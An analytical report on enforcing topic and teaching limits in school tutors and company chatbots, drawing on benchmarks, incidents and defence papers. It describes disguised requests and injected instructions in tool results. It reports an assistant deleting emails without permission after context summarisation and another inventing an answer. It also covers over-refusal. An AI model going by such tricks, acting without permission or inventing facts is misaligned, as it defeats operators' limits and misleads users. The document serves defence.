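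Models were less reliable at including content that the operator required. In one type of scenario, the system prompt requires a record to include certain details, and the user tries to get the model to omit them. Compliance with the system prompt was only 68.7%. A school might similarly require every answer about an experiment to include the safety note from the course file. If a student asked for a short version without the note and the assistant left it out, the reply would break the rule even though it was on topic and could consist entirely of approved material.

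### Instructions in the course material

Retrieved course material can contain text that looks like an instruction to the assistant. For example, a French worksheet may tell students to write their answers in French. If the assistant retrieves it to answer a question in English, it should recognise that the instruction is for students and reply in English.

*IH-Benchmark* tests a hostile version of this problem by placing unwanted instructions in tool results such as emails, files and web pages. Models resisted these instructions 69.6% of the time on average, compared with 84.6% for all types of conflict between the system prompt and the user. They resisted instructions to disclose another person's support tickets (86.8%) much more often than instructions to change the language of the reply (45.9%) or misreport what the source contained (45.4%). The last result matters most for a source limit,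 because a student could upload a file that changes how the assistant describes the course material.

A model that complies with topic limits may still follow instructions in tool results. With reasoning enabled, Grok 4.20 complied with 98.9% of topic and stance limits but resisted only 61.2% of instructions in tool results. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 resisted all of those instructions.

A detailed system-prompt warning about tool results raised average resistance from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok improved from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Nova 2 Lite, which started at almost the same point, reached only 35.2%. As with the reminders, the average effect of better wording doesn't predict its effect on a particular model.

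### Why the two benchmarks give different rates

In one benchmark, a Llama model refused 4% of disguised requests, while the other benchmark reports 97% compliance with limits to a single subject. Several differences between the tests contribute to this gap.

*IH-Benchmark* includes newer models, up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4. The newest in OffTopicEval are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and some of its open models have fewer than two billion parameters and are unlikely to make good tutors. But model age and size can't fully explain the difference in results, because both benchmarks tested a Qwen 3 model with 235 billion parameters, though perhaps not the same release. It refused 99.32% of plain questions and 28.70% of disguised ones in OffTopicEval, and followed 72.6% of topic and stance limits in *IH-Benchmark*.

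*IH-Benchmark* and OffTopicEval also disguise requests differently. *IH-Benchmark* contains indirect requests, in which an ordinary-looking task leads to forbidden content. For instance, when the system prompt bans the word "example", the user asks what "e.g." means and wants a couple of examples. Across all types of system-prompt rule, models complied 83.1% of the time with indirect requests and 85.8% with direct ones, so this indirectness made little difference. In OffTopicEval, the rewriting model used the assistant's refusal message to tailor a disguise to that assistant's job. This is a much harder test, and probably a better model of a student determined to get around the restriction.

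Prompt wording also affects compliance. In *IH-Benchmark*, adding an instruction to ignore override attempts, along with other strengthening clauses, raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. OffTopicEval's prompts already had such instructions, so weak wording is unlikely to explain its lower refusal rates.

The benchmarks measure success differently. OffTopicEval counts refusals, while *IH-Benchmark* counts any reply that avoids the forbidden content. In its scenarios with topic limits, 73.93% of replies refused and another 16.92% didn't fulfil the request in some other way, perhaps by steering back to the permitted subject, as the recipe app in OpenAI's *Model Spec* is supposed to do when someone asks for sports news. The failures were the 5.37% of replies that partly fulfilled the request and the 3.65% that fulfilled it completely. A school would need to decide whether an assistant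 passes if it declines to write an essay but supplies an outline.

The main rates in both benchmarks come from tests with a single user message, but a tutoring session usually has many. OffTopicEval adds the small follow-up tests described above, and *IH-Benchmark* leaves longer conversations to later work.

### How rules weaken in long conversations

An assistant can restate its rules correctly and still break them. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models 38 research briefs, each with five to eight firm requirements, such as a budget. Over six turns, the user kept asking for improvements, such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof used a separate copy of the conversation to ask the model to restate the requirements.

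The models restated the requirements almost perfectly but often broke them in the final proposal. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, this happened in 7.9% of GPT-5.4's conversations and 93.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the rates ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. In most of the failures Opus counted, the proposal stretched a requirement rather than clearly violating it, which helps explain why the judges disagreed so much.

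Human raters confirmed that real violations became more common, finding at least one in 7.7% of proposals written in a single turn and 36.6% of those written under pressure. The loss was smaller in conversations of the same length in which the user only typed "Continue", so the repeated demands seem to have mattered more than the number of turns.

The task was research planning, and the user never asked the model to break a rule. But a student who keeps asking for one more hint, as GPT Tutor's prompt allowed, puts similar pressure on a teaching limit. A teacher who asked the assistant to recite its rules would get a perfect answer but learn very little about whether it follows them. Kruthof also had the models review the brief halfway through, which reduced violations for some models but not others.

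Models can also drift from an assigned role. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, gave two small, older models occupations such as corporate lawyer and found that their answers became less typical of the role over 30 turns. Strengthening the role by altering the models' internal activations during generation made single answers more typical of it but didn't slow the decline. The study doesn't test refusals, so it is only indirect evidence about topic limits.

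### How rules disappear when software shortens the conversation

A rule can also disappear from the input. When a conversation approaches the maximum length a model can read, the software often replaces the older part with a summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects standing instructions that users give during a conversation.

In one experiment, a user asked an assistant to suggest emails to delete but told it "don't act until I tell you to." The assistant obeyed in all 100 sessions while it had the full conversation. After the software summarised the conversation and the user told the assistant to carry on, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. The summary kept the rule in only 25 sessions and omitted it in 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions. When the user repeated the rule straight after the summary, the number of sessions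 with deletions fell to 13.

Across a wider set of tests, the summarising methods kept only 17% of such instructions on average. The summaries mainly covered the task and the next steps, and tended to leave out rules about how to do the task. Wang and colleagues preserved more than 90% of the rules by having a separate program collect them and attach them to the summary.

This problem is less likely to affect a school's system prompt than rules given in the chat, because software normally sends the system prompt in full with every request. A teacher might start a session by typing "no solutions until everyone has tried the first exercise", and a later summary might include the exercise but omit the rule. The remedy is to put such rules in the system prompt or have the software store them separately.

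The tests mostly summarised conversations of about 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 words. A lesson could approach that length because retrieved passages count towards it too. With the default settings of the search tool in the RockStartIT Tutor, one search could return up to 16,000 tokens. If the software kept every passage in the conversation, six searches could add up to 96,000 tokens.

### What a 97% rate means for a school

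An assistant that correctly handles 97% of off-topic requests still gives off-topic answers to the other 3%. At that rate, if 1,000 students at a school each sent ten off-topic requests, they would get 300 off-topic answers.

The number also depends on how students ask. Suppose they send 100,000 messages in a year, of which 90,000 are permitted questions, 9,500 are plain off-topic questions and 500 are disguised requests. This mix is invented, but it allows a rough comparison using the English rates from OffTopicEval:

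| Model | Benchmark score | Off-topic answers | Permitted questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.45 | about 490 | about 170 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.09 | about 14 | about 4,700 |
| GPT-5 | 89.04 | about 340 | about 860 |

GPT-5 gives fewer off-topic answers than Claude Opus 4.1 in this example, despite its much lower score, because the score weights plain and disguised requests equally and only one off-topic request in twenty here is disguised. If half of them were disguised, GPT-5 would give about 1,900 off-topic answers and Claude would still give about 480. Even at one in twenty, disguised requests account for more than half of GPT-5's off-topic answers.

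Gemini refuses almost every question outside its job, but it also refuses thousands of legitimate ones. For a school, that could easily be the worst of the three results because, as Pisan points out, students go elsewhere if they are refused too often.

The exact figures may be unreliable. The 97.1% in *IH-Benchmark* is an average over 32 configurations, and the single configuration a school uses might do much better or worse. The average also rests on only 15 scenarios, so a model that always failed one of them would lose almost seven percentage points.

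Students also ask different questions from those in the tests. They ask a programming tutor for essays, jokes and advice about friends, and rarely send it multiple-choice questions on jurisprudence. They make spelling mistakes and switch languages, and many of their questions are hard to classify. Lei and colleagues kept a permitted question only if all three checkers considered it within the assistant's job. This makes the test clean but removes cases like a biology question in a computing course about bees.

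Some questions belong in the conversation even though the assistant can't answer them. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that was asking a colleague for permission to delete some code repositories. The colleague asked a reasonable question that the assistant had no information about, and the assistant invented the answer "1-2 weeks". A student might similarly ask a course assistant when the marks will come out. A test of topic limits would count an invented date as a success because the question is on topic.

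A benchmark treats each request as a separate trial, but students can share wordings that work. If one student finds a way to get the assistant to answer off-topic questions, the whole class may be using it within hours. The failure rate could then rise quickly without any change to the model or the prompt. A school can't estimate this from a benchmark, so it would need to keep testing after launch and read a sample of real conversations, with students' consent.

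## Company assistants used for unrelated tasks

Most people know about company assistants doing unrelated tasks from screenshots rather than benchmarks. In some of the best-known screenshots of 2026, Pepper, the chat assistant of the American restaurant chain Chipotle, apparently wrote program code for users.

Chipotle's assistant, Pepper, is older than ChatGPT. Chipotle launched it on Facebook Messenger in summer 2020, and customers can order through it, according to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* (4 June 2026). Fortune's *How Chipotle uses the cloud to stay on top of mobile app* (2025) described Pepper as answering guests' questions in real time.

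### From a LinkedIn post to a coding tool

In March 2026, Nishant Hooda, the head of Docket, posted an exchange on LinkedIn in which Pepper, Chipotle's customer service assistant, answered coding questions. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) covered the post on 24 March and stated that Chipotle had since stopped customers from having irrelevant conversations with Pepper. The same article lists Docket among the firms whose products test assistants for faults, so Hooda had a commercial interest in the subject, though that doesn't make the post false.

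Another developer, Maksim Soltan, found a way to use Pepper from outside Chipotle's chat window. Rob Dezendorf, a technologist in Brooklyn, then made Pepper the default model in a copy of OpenCode, a free AI coding tool, and named the result ChipotlAI Max. Latent Space's *Chipotlai Max* (2026) reports that the project appeared on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, on 2 June and had 63 stars, which are roughly bookmarks. Two days later Gizmodo counted 824. Dezendorf told Gizmodo that the project began as a joke and caught on because people want more AI computing than they can afford.

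Gizmodo reports that Chipotle quickly changed its product so that nobody could connect to it this way again. This June change controlled who could reach the assistant and by what route, whereas the March change, if it happened, limited the assistant's topics. A company can restrict access in this way and still have an assistant that writes code for anyone who opens the official chat window.

The two reports are hard to reconcile. If Pepper had stopped discussing unrelated subjects in March, a coding tool built on it in June should have been useless. The March fix may have been partial or worked only in the official chat window. It may not have happened at all, since CX Foundation gives no source for it.

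### Was the first post real?

V8 Global's *The McDonald's AI Story Was Fake* says the Chipotle post was "confirmed" to be Photoshopped, but doesn't say who confirmed it. The article is mainly about a similar story, in which a McDonald's assistant supposedly wrote Python code. It cites the business magazine Fast Company as reporting that McDonald's investigated and found no evidence of this. V8 Global is a weak source. It places the McDonald's story in late 2024, while Pignati (2026), in *McDonald's Chatbot*, dates it to April 2026.

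Pignati's article, on the website of the AI security company NeuralTrust, has a worse problem because it presents the McDonald's story as fact and uses the Chipotle story to argue that the whole industry has the same weakness. Both stories are disputed, so neither can confirm the other. Fabricated stories about restaurant chains are also common. The communications chief of Texas Roadhouse told the trade publication Restaurant Business that AI-generated fakes about the chain now appeared every week.

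Chipotle itself could settle most of this, but neither Gizmodo nor CX Foundation quotes a statement from the company, and V8 Global doesn't either.

Whether the posts are real also depends on what type of program Pepper is. An earlier TechTarget article says Pepper used natural language processing, a broad term for software that handles ordinary language, and that customers could file complaints with it. Many assistants of that period matched each message to a prepared reply. Such a program couldn't write Python however a customer phrased the request, so if Pepper still worked that way in 2026, the posts must be fake.

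Gizmodo identifies the technology as Amelia, from the software company IPsoft, and contrasts it with newer assistants that run on ChatGPT. *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026) quotes the coding project's page, which also names IPsoft's Amelia and adds "not Claude, not GPT". But Amelia is a product for building assistants, and such a product can pass messages to another company's language model. If Pepper did write working code, a language model must have generated it, and neither article identifies which one.

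Pepper probably did write code in June, because ChipotlAI Max was public, hundreds of programmers had bookmarked it, and Gizmodo reports that Chipotle reacted. The first post from March is less certain, and could even be a fake that led people to discover a real fault.

Nobody has published Pepper's prompt, so we don't know whether it contained a topic limit. If it only described Chipotle's menu and opening hours, then Pepper didn't break a rule when it wrote code.

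### A comics shop's assistant

A demonstration in Prague gives better evidence about topic limits, though it concerns a much smaller business. Brejlová's *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery* ("Your company chatbot may be working for hackers", November 2026) describes how Chema Alonso, a Spanish security researcher and a vice-president at the internet company Cloudflare, tested an online comic shop's assistant. It refused when Alonso asked plainly for programming help, but wrote the code when he attached a coding task to a request for help choosing a comic.

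The refusal shows that something was keeping the assistant on its subject, whether an instruction from the shop or the model's own inference about its role, but a disguised request got past it. Many models in OffTopicEval showed the same pattern. Alonso also admitted that the trick doesn't always work and that its success depends on the model and the wording.

### What the lawyers thought

Some people online suggested that ChipotlAI Max broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American law against unauthorised access to computers. The lawyers Gizmodo interviewed thought this was very unlikely, because anyone can use Pepper for free. Joseph DeMarco, who specialises in cybercrime, pointed out that nobody had guessed a password, and compared the project to taking too many free samples of cheese at a supermarket.

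Chipotle might have a better claim under its terms of use, which forbid altering the service except as needed for its intended purpose. Yafit Lev-Aritz, who teaches law at Baruch College, thought that turning a customer assistant into a coding tool clearly fell outside that purpose, but that Chipotle would struggle to prove damages.

Lev-Aritz saw more legal risk in Dezendorf's invitation to other developers to do the same with other companies' assistants. The invitation is evidence of intent, which could strengthen a criminal case, and each new target is another company that might sue. Dezendorf was more pessimistic than the lawyers and told Gizmodo, "It's definitely not legal."

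This reasoning may not carry over to a school. Pepper was open to everyone, whereas a school's assistant usually requires a login. An outsider who used a pupil's password would be much closer to what the law was written for. If a pupil uses their own account to get the tutor to write a history essay, that is a matter for the school's rules.

### Earlier incidents

CX Foundation collects several older cases, and most of them are better documented than Chipotle's because the company responded in public.

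| Assistant | What it did | What failed | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet dealership, December 2023 | Agreed to sell a new car for $1 | Source limit, if it had one | The dealership didn't honour the deal |
| DPD (parcel delivery), January 2024 | Swore, and wrote a poem about how bad DPD was | Topic limit and tone | DPD quickly amended it and blamed a faulty system update |
| Virgin Money, 2025 | Took offence at the word "virgin" | It objected to a permitted question | A member of staff answered the question and promised improvements |
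| Woolworths (Australian supermarkets), February 2026 | Talked about its mother, unprompted | Topic limit | Woolworths removed that part of its script |

Selling cars was the Chevrolet assistant's subject, though the case is often described as an assistant going off topic. The customer, Chris Bakke, said they could pay only $1, and the assistant agreed. A perfect topic limit would have allowed this conversation. The dealership needed a source limit, so that any price came from its own list, or a rule that the assistant couldn't agree to a sale. CX Foundation doesn't mention any change to the assistant afterwards.

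Ashley Beauchamp, a DPD customer, started asking the company's assistant for other things, including the poem, only after failing to get an answer to an ordinary query or reach a human. A topic limit would have prevented the poem, but Beauchamp still wouldn't have had an answer.

If DPD's explanation is right, the assistant may have behaved acceptably until the update, in which case the update made earlier tests invalid. Schools face the same problem when a supplier switches the model behind a tutor.

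Woolworths' assistant told family stories without anyone tricking it into doing so. The company reported that the stories probably came from its own staff's attempt to make the assistant more personable. Extra style instructions can therefore unintentionally weaken a topic limit.

### Why an incident gives no failure rate

A genuine incident proves that a failure can happen to real users of a real product. This is useful evidence because a benchmark's assistants are imaginary and its questions come from researchers. But it is almost no evidence of how often the failure happens.

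Suppose an assistant has *N* conversations, a share *p* of them go wrong, and a share *q* of those failures end up in a post that spreads. The expected number of public incidents is

*N* × *p* × *q*.

One famous incident in a million conversations is the expected result if 1% of conversations fail and one failure in 10,000 becomes famous, but also if 0.01% fail and one failure in 100 becomes famous. The first assistant fails a hundred times as often as the second, but an outside observer can't tell them apart. Measured refusal rates avoid this problem because the testers know how many questions they asked.

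The share *q* also depends heavily on how funny the failure is. People find it funny when a burrito assistant writes Python, but not when it gives the wrong closing time or refuses a sensible question, so mistaken refusals rarely get noticed. Virgin Money's assistant is the exception, and it became known because it objected to the word "virgin".

For a school, *q* may be close to zero, because pupils who find a wording that makes the tutor do their homework have no reason to tell the staff. A year without complaints is therefore poor evidence that the limits work.

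When an assistant answers an off-topic question, its operator may have set no topic limit, worded one badly, or written a good one that a user got around. The operator should respond by adding a rule, rewriting it, or enforcing it outside the prompt, respectively. A screenshot of the answer looks the same in all three cases, so without the prompt, readers can't tell which one occurred. After the Chipotle story, Ian Jacobs, an analyst at Opus Research, advised companies to enforce an assistant's scope in the product and not only in the prompt. The advice is sensible, but the story doesn't establish that a prompt had failed.

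An incident report would be far more useful with the full conversation, the date, the number of attempts and a second person who got the same result. One case has some of this evidence. In March 2026, someone posted about getting free coding help from Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and Jacobs later gave CX Foundation another example of Rufus going off task.

### Which costs would matter in a school

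The most obvious cost is computing, since the operator pays for each reply, whatever it is about. CX Foundation thought Chipotle had risked significant sums, while Lev-Aritz thought its costs weren't meaningfully affected, and neither gave a figure. They may have had different users in mind. A few people posting jokes would cost very little, but one busy programmer could cost as much as a thousand customers, because a customer's question might take a thousand tokens and a coding tool can easily use a million in an afternoon.

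Unrelated use should be a small worry for a school. The school knows roughly how many pupils it has and can give each account a daily allowance. Outsiders have little to gain if they can't log in, and pupils who want free AI can usually find it elsewhere.

The embarrassment did Chipotle little harm, as people mostly made jokes. A penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their systems) writing for TechTarget was at first unimpressed by the Chevrolet case for the same reason, but later came to see such manipulation as a serious threat. The danger grows when an assistant can do more than produce text. Brejlová notes that some company assistants can search internal documents, emails and databases, so a user who can steer the assistant may be able to get at those too. A course tutor that can read only course files can leak little confidential information, but one with access to marks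 or other pupils' messages could expose them. The safest remedy is not to give it that access.

Embarrassment can also be more personal in a school. DPD, a large company, survived a rude poem, but one about a named teacher or classmate, written by the school's own software, could really hurt someone.

Wrong statements made in the operator's name are more serious. Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline then refused to give. Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal that the chatbot was "responsible for its own actions", but the tribunal rejected the argument. The customer hadn't tried to trick the chatbot, and a pupil could just as innocently ask whether calculators are allowed in the exam or when the coursework is due, get a confident wrong answer, and lose marks. A topic limit wouldn't prevent this, because both questions are about the course.

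Unlike Chipotle, a school also has to worry about lost learning. When Pepper writes a Python function, the user gets free code and the company pays a fraction of a cent. When a programming tutor writes the same function, the answer is on topic and may well be correct, but the pupil has skipped the exercise. This failure is less likely to be publicized, and the pupil may not notice having learned less, as happened in the Turkish trial.

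## Limits enforced by training, filters and a separate lesson planner

Developers have also tried to enforce limits outside the prompt by training the model to refuse, using a separate program to check messages, and having another program plan the lesson while the model conducts the conversation.

### Training a model to refuse other tasks

In October 2024, Yunis, Huo and colleagues at IBM published *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, which tested whether training could restrict a general model to a few tasks. They gave each model one set of tasks to accept and another to reject. For example, a model might have to judge whether a film review was positive but refuse to summarise news or write stories. By default, they trained each model on 2,048 prompts to accept and 2,048 to reject. The correct response to every rejected prompt was "I cannot answer that."

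They compared a two-sentence system prompt with several methods that added training to it:

| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| System prompt only | Nothing in the model |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The weights, so that the model imitates the correct response to each training prompt |
| Direct preference optimisation | The weights, so that the model favours the correct response over the wrong one |
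| Circuit breakers | The weights, so that rejected prompts no longer produce their usual internal activations |
| Probe | Nothing in the model, but a small extra network reads its activations and decides whether to accept the prompt |

Circuit breakers work in an unusual way. Let *r*(*x*) be the original model's activations for a prompt *x*, and *r*′(*x*) the activations after training. Training makes these two quantities small:

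accepted prompts: ‖*r*(*x*) − *r*′(*x*)‖²

rejected prompts: max(0, cos(*r*(*x*), *r*′(*x*)))

Circuit-breaker training keeps the activations for accepted tasks where they were and pushes those for rejected tasks towards a right angle with the originals, which makes the reply incoherent. When a prompt asked for a letter to one's younger self, the model with only a system prompt wrote it, while the model with circuit breakers produced "words words TV, words TV" and continued in the same way. A school would have to detect such output and replace it with a polite refusal.

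In one experiment, Yunis and colleagues trained two assistants from Mistral 7B, a small open model. The mathematics assistant learned to accept word problems and simulated program execution, and to reject six kinds of language task. The language assistant did the reverse. Neither was trained on question answering or general requests such as recipes, so the team used these to test how well refusals carried over to unfamiliar tasks.

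| Method | Maths assistant: permitted tasks refused | Maths assistant: familiar off-topic tasks refused | Maths assistant: unfamiliar tasks refused | Language assistant: unfamiliar tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 16% | 33% | 28% | 42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0% | 99% | 52% | 28% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 1% | 100% | 78% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 16% | 100% | 96% | 79% |
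| Probe | 4% | 100% | 93% | 91% |

Fine-tuning worked almost perfectly on the kinds of request covered in training, but much less well on others. The fine-tuned language assistant refused fewer unfamiliar requests than the one with only a prompt. The requests it was trained to refuse were all about mathematics and programming, so it may have learned to refuse those subjects and answer everything else.

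A separate experiment supports that explanation. The researchers kept the number of rejected examples the same but drew them from more kinds of task. Circuit breakers did better when variety was low, and fine-tuning did much better as it increased. The number of examples mattered less, and most methods worked quite well with as few as 128. A school training a programming tutor would therefore gain more from a few examples each of essays, jokes, football questions and requests for advice than from thousands of history essays.

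Training could also teach a model fairly fine distinctions, such as accepting news summaries but rejecting all other summaries. Every training method did this well when the rejected examples included the other kinds of summary. A school might similarly train a tutor to accept this term's programming topics and reject next term's.

The limits were weaker against deliberate attacks. One attack put a permitted question and its answer before the off-topic request. The system prompt and fine-tuning did poorly across the attacks, while circuit breakers and the probe did better. Yunis and colleagues concluded that none of the methods was close to perfect.

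### What followed the IBM study

The finding that prompts are "very insufficient" is out of date for the best models. The study used models with at most 8 billion parameters and a very short prompt. A year later, OffTopicEval showed that a much longer prompt can work very well with a stronger model. Developers had also begun training models to follow whatever limits an operator sets, as in OpenAI's work on ranking instructions, so that one model could serve many operators.

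*Steering to Say No* (2026) tested models that process images and text on subjects such as physics and art theory. Fine-tuning with only 200 training examples was unreliable. In the physics tests, refusals of out-of-scope questions ranged from 7.5% to 97.5% depending on the model. Steering, which alters a model's activations while it generates a reply, beat fine-tuning in 41 of 48 comparisons. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) proposes a check that learns only from permitted requests, so a school would not need to collect off-topic ones. The paper warns that wrongful refusals could affect some groups of users or topics more than others.

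Delcourt, Baek and colleagues object that people can often undo fine-tuning and recover what the original model knew. This matters less for a pupil who can only type messages than for someone with access to the weights. They also object that fine-tuned models remain vulnerable to adversarial prompts, which applies to both kinds of user.

Fine-tuning, preference training and circuit breakers change how likely the model is to refuse, but its own output still determines whether it does. The probe determines whether a question is accepted or refused, but the model still determines the content of every accepted reply. Training of this kind also sets no source limit, so a tutor trained to accept programming questions could still explain evenness with binary digits. If a teacher changes the syllabus, the tutor may need retraining, whereas editing a prompt takes a minute.

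### A filter that checks the question

A filter can stop an off-topic question before the model receives it. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes one from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, which has used it internally since September 2024.

The filter compares a question with the assistant's system prompt. It estimates the probability that the question is off-topic, from 0 to 1, and the operator picks the threshold for blocking questions. A lower threshold catches more off-topic questions but also blocks more permitted ones. GovTech's users typically choose a value between 0.4 and 0.6.

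A new assistant has no real user questions to learn from, so the researchers used GPT-4o to generate more than two million pairs of a system prompt and a user's question, half of them on topic and half off. They trained two small classifiers on part of this collection. One reads the prompt and the question together, while the other converts each into numbers separately and then compares them. Either classifier takes about 0.03 seconds per question on an ordinary graphics processor.

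They tested the filters on 17,201 invented pairs held back from training. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming half of the pairs were on topic.

| Method | Off-topic questions caught | Blocked questions that were off-topic | Permitted questions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reading both texts together | 99% | 99% | about 1% |
| Classifier reading them separately | 95% | 99% | about 1% |
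| GPT-4o mini asked to classify the question | 99% | 95% | about 5% |
| GPT-4o told in its prompt to refuse | 97% | 94% | about 6% |
| Simple comparison of embeddings | 42% | 97% | about 1% |

A larger share of blocked questions would be permitted ones in a school, where most questions are permitted. Suppose students send 90,000 permitted questions and 10,000 off-topic ones. The best classifier would block 9,900 of the off-topic questions and about 900 of the permitted ones, so roughly one in twelve blocked questions would be permitted.

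The classifier that did best on invented questions did worse than the other on requests from outside sources. Chua and colleagues paired harmful requests from three outside collections with random system prompts, reasoning that a narrow assistant should treat them all as off-topic. The classifier that read the system prompt and the request together, which had done best on the invented questions, caught 74 to 83% of them, while the other caught 86 to 99%. These requests were very different from a pupil's attempt to get an essay written, so a school can't use these results to choose between the classifiers.

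A filter that receives only the system prompt and the latest message could also easily block a legitimate follow-up question. For example, a student who has just learned to test whether 8 is even might type "And for 9?", which contains nothing about programming. Chua and colleagues left multi-turn conversations to future work.

### Results on real questions

A study at JPMorgan Chase suggests how much invented test questions can overstate a filter's performance. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, trained small models to detect off-topic questions to a chatbot for a cash-management product, then tested them on 200 real questions that people had labelled, 154 permitted and 46 off-topic.

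The training set combined 250 real permitted questions with 250 invented off-topic ones. To make the invented questions more realistic, one language model wrote them and a second tried to tell them apart from real ones. A third model used the second's explanations to revise the first's instructions, and the process repeated. A classifier trained on the resulting questions did clearly better than one trained on questions written in a single pass.

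The best filter classified only 76% of the 200 questions correctly. Allowing every question would have been correct for 77%, because 154 were permitted. This imbalance makes accuracy a poor measure, so the researchers also reported macro F1, which gives the permitted and off-topic groups equal weight. The best filter's macro F1 was 0.66, compared with 0.45 for GPT-5.2 working from a prompt.

Judging by the two scores, the best filter caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic questions and wrongly flagged about 24 of the 154 permitted ones. A school would probably find that unacceptable. The test covered one chatbot and a small set of questions, and the bank's own rules determined which questions were off-topic, so GovTech's filter might do better or worse in a classroom. A school should want results on its own students' questions before it relies on a figure such as 99%.

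A filter on questions replaces the model's decision about whether to answer, but it doesn't control what the answer contains. For example, "How do I find out whether a number is even?" belongs to the programming course, so even a perfect filter would let it through. The model could then give the full solution or use a method the course doesn't cover.

### A filter that checks the reply

A filter on replies can catch some of these problems. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes one with a mathematical guarantee. It uses a second, smaller language model, called the guide, trained only on text from the permitted subject.

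The large model *L* drafts a reply *y* to the user's message *x*. The software then calculates how probable the draft is under *L* and under the guide *G*. If the draft has *N* tokens, the software accepts it when

log₂[*L*(*y* | *x*) / *G*(*y*)] ≤ *kN*,

where the operator chooses *k*. If the draft fails, the large model tries again, up to *T* times, and then the software declines the request.

In Emde and colleagues' illustration, the large model gives each token of a draft a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 if the draft is on topic and 0.01 if it isn't. The large model's probability is therefore 2 times the guide's for each token of the on-topic draft and 10 times for each token of the off-topic one. With *k* = 2, the rule allows a ratio of up to 4 per token, so only the on-topic draft passes.

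The guide never receives the user's message, so a clever wording can't affect its calculation. This leads to the guarantee. For any message *x*, the probability that the whole system outputs a particular reply *y* is at most

2^(*kN*) × *T* × *G*(*y*).

For an off-topic reply of 20 tokens with the probabilities above and one attempt, the limit is 4²⁰ × 0.01²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸. This limit holds for every possible message, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, a guarantee that no refusal rate measured on a benchmark can provide.

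However, the guarantee covers one exact wording at a time. A history essay can be written in a vast number of ways, and a tiny limit on each doesn't guarantee a tiny chance of getting any of them. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't add up the limits for all forbidden replies, so they estimate the worst case from a sample. A school therefore can't read 10⁻²⁸ as the chance that its tutor goes off topic.

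The guide also measures how closely a reply resembles course text, not whether the course supports it. A guide trained on a programming course might well give a low probability to a paragraph about binary digits, which would help a little with the source limit. But the false statement "7 divided by 2 leaves a remainder of 0" could pass because it uses the course's vocabulary. A complete solution to an exercise could also pass, since courses contain a lot of working code.

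With this filter, the model can't send an unchecked reply, but it still determines the facts, the method and the amount of help in the replies that pass. A smaller *k* strengthens the guarantee but rejects more good replies.

### What England's standards ask of school products

England's Department for Education sets out standards for AI products in schools in *Generative AI*, updated in January 2026. It expects products to reliably prevent users from accessing "harmful or inappropriate content". The filtering must work throughout a conversation, across languages and common misspellings, and suit the learner's age and needs. The filtering section does not require products to block harmless off-syllabus content, so a programming tutor that discusses football could still meet it.

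A supplier must state a product's intended purpose, including its learning focus or subject, and the product should consistently perform as intended. A school could reasonably complain if a product sold as a programming tutor wrote history essays. But the filtering section sets no minimum refusal rate or maximum number of false alarms, so the school would have to set its own.

The standards are much more specific about teaching limits. Under *Generative AI*, products should by default begin with hints or partial steps, ask learners for their own ideas, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. They should also record prompts and responses and report how often learners ask the system to do their thinking for them. These requirements go further than a prompt such as "give hints only", because a school can check the records to see what happened. Deciding whether an attempt was genuine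 is still difficult, since students can guess.

### A program that plans the lesson

A filter can only accept or reject existing text. In *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (Tio, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026), a separate program also decides what to teach next, while a language model conducts the dialogue.

The system begins with a request such as "I want to learn more about tariffs and sanctions". A language model breaks the subject into concepts and links each one to the concepts a learner needs first. The result is a prerequisite graph of at most 20 concepts, which stays the same for the rest of the lesson. A small graph for this request might look like this:

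| Concept | Learn first |
|---|---|
| International relations | (nothing) |
| Supply and demand | (nothing) |
| Diplomacy | International relations |
| Trade balances | Supply and demand |
| Tariffs and sanctions | Diplomacy, trade balances |

The planner is a small neural network. It receives the graph and a few counts for each concept, such as the number of good answers so far and the number of poor answers in a row. It might select international relations as the first concept. The language model then asks a question about that concept, and the student replies in ordinary words. The same model judges whether the reply shows understanding and passes a yes or no to the planner, which selects the next concept.

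If a student does well on international relations and then gives two poor answers on diplomacy, the problem could be diplomacy itself or a gap in an earlier topic, so the planner has to decide whether to continue or go back. A good answer is more informative because the system takes it as evidence that the student also knows the prerequisites. An economics student might need only a turn or two on trade balances and many more on diplomacy, while a business owner might need the opposite.

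Tio and colleagues trained the planner by trial and error on simulated students, without a language model. Each concept *v* has a hidden number *k*ᵥ, on average 3, which is how many successful exchanges the student needs to master it. After *n* interactions, the chance of a good answer is

min(*n*/*k*ᵥ, 1) if the student has mastered all the prerequisites, and 0 otherwise.

The planner received a reward when the student mastered the whole graph and a small penalty for each turn. It was trained on 80 topics, with many combinations of prior knowledge and difficulty.

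### How the planner compared with language models alone

The main test used ten new topics, including atomic structure, democracy and ancient Egypt. A lesson succeeded if the simulated student mastered every concept within 100 turns. In the tests with dialogue, another language model turned the student's good and poor answers into sentences.

| Tutor | Lessons in which the student mastered everything | Average share of concepts mastered |
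|---|---|---|
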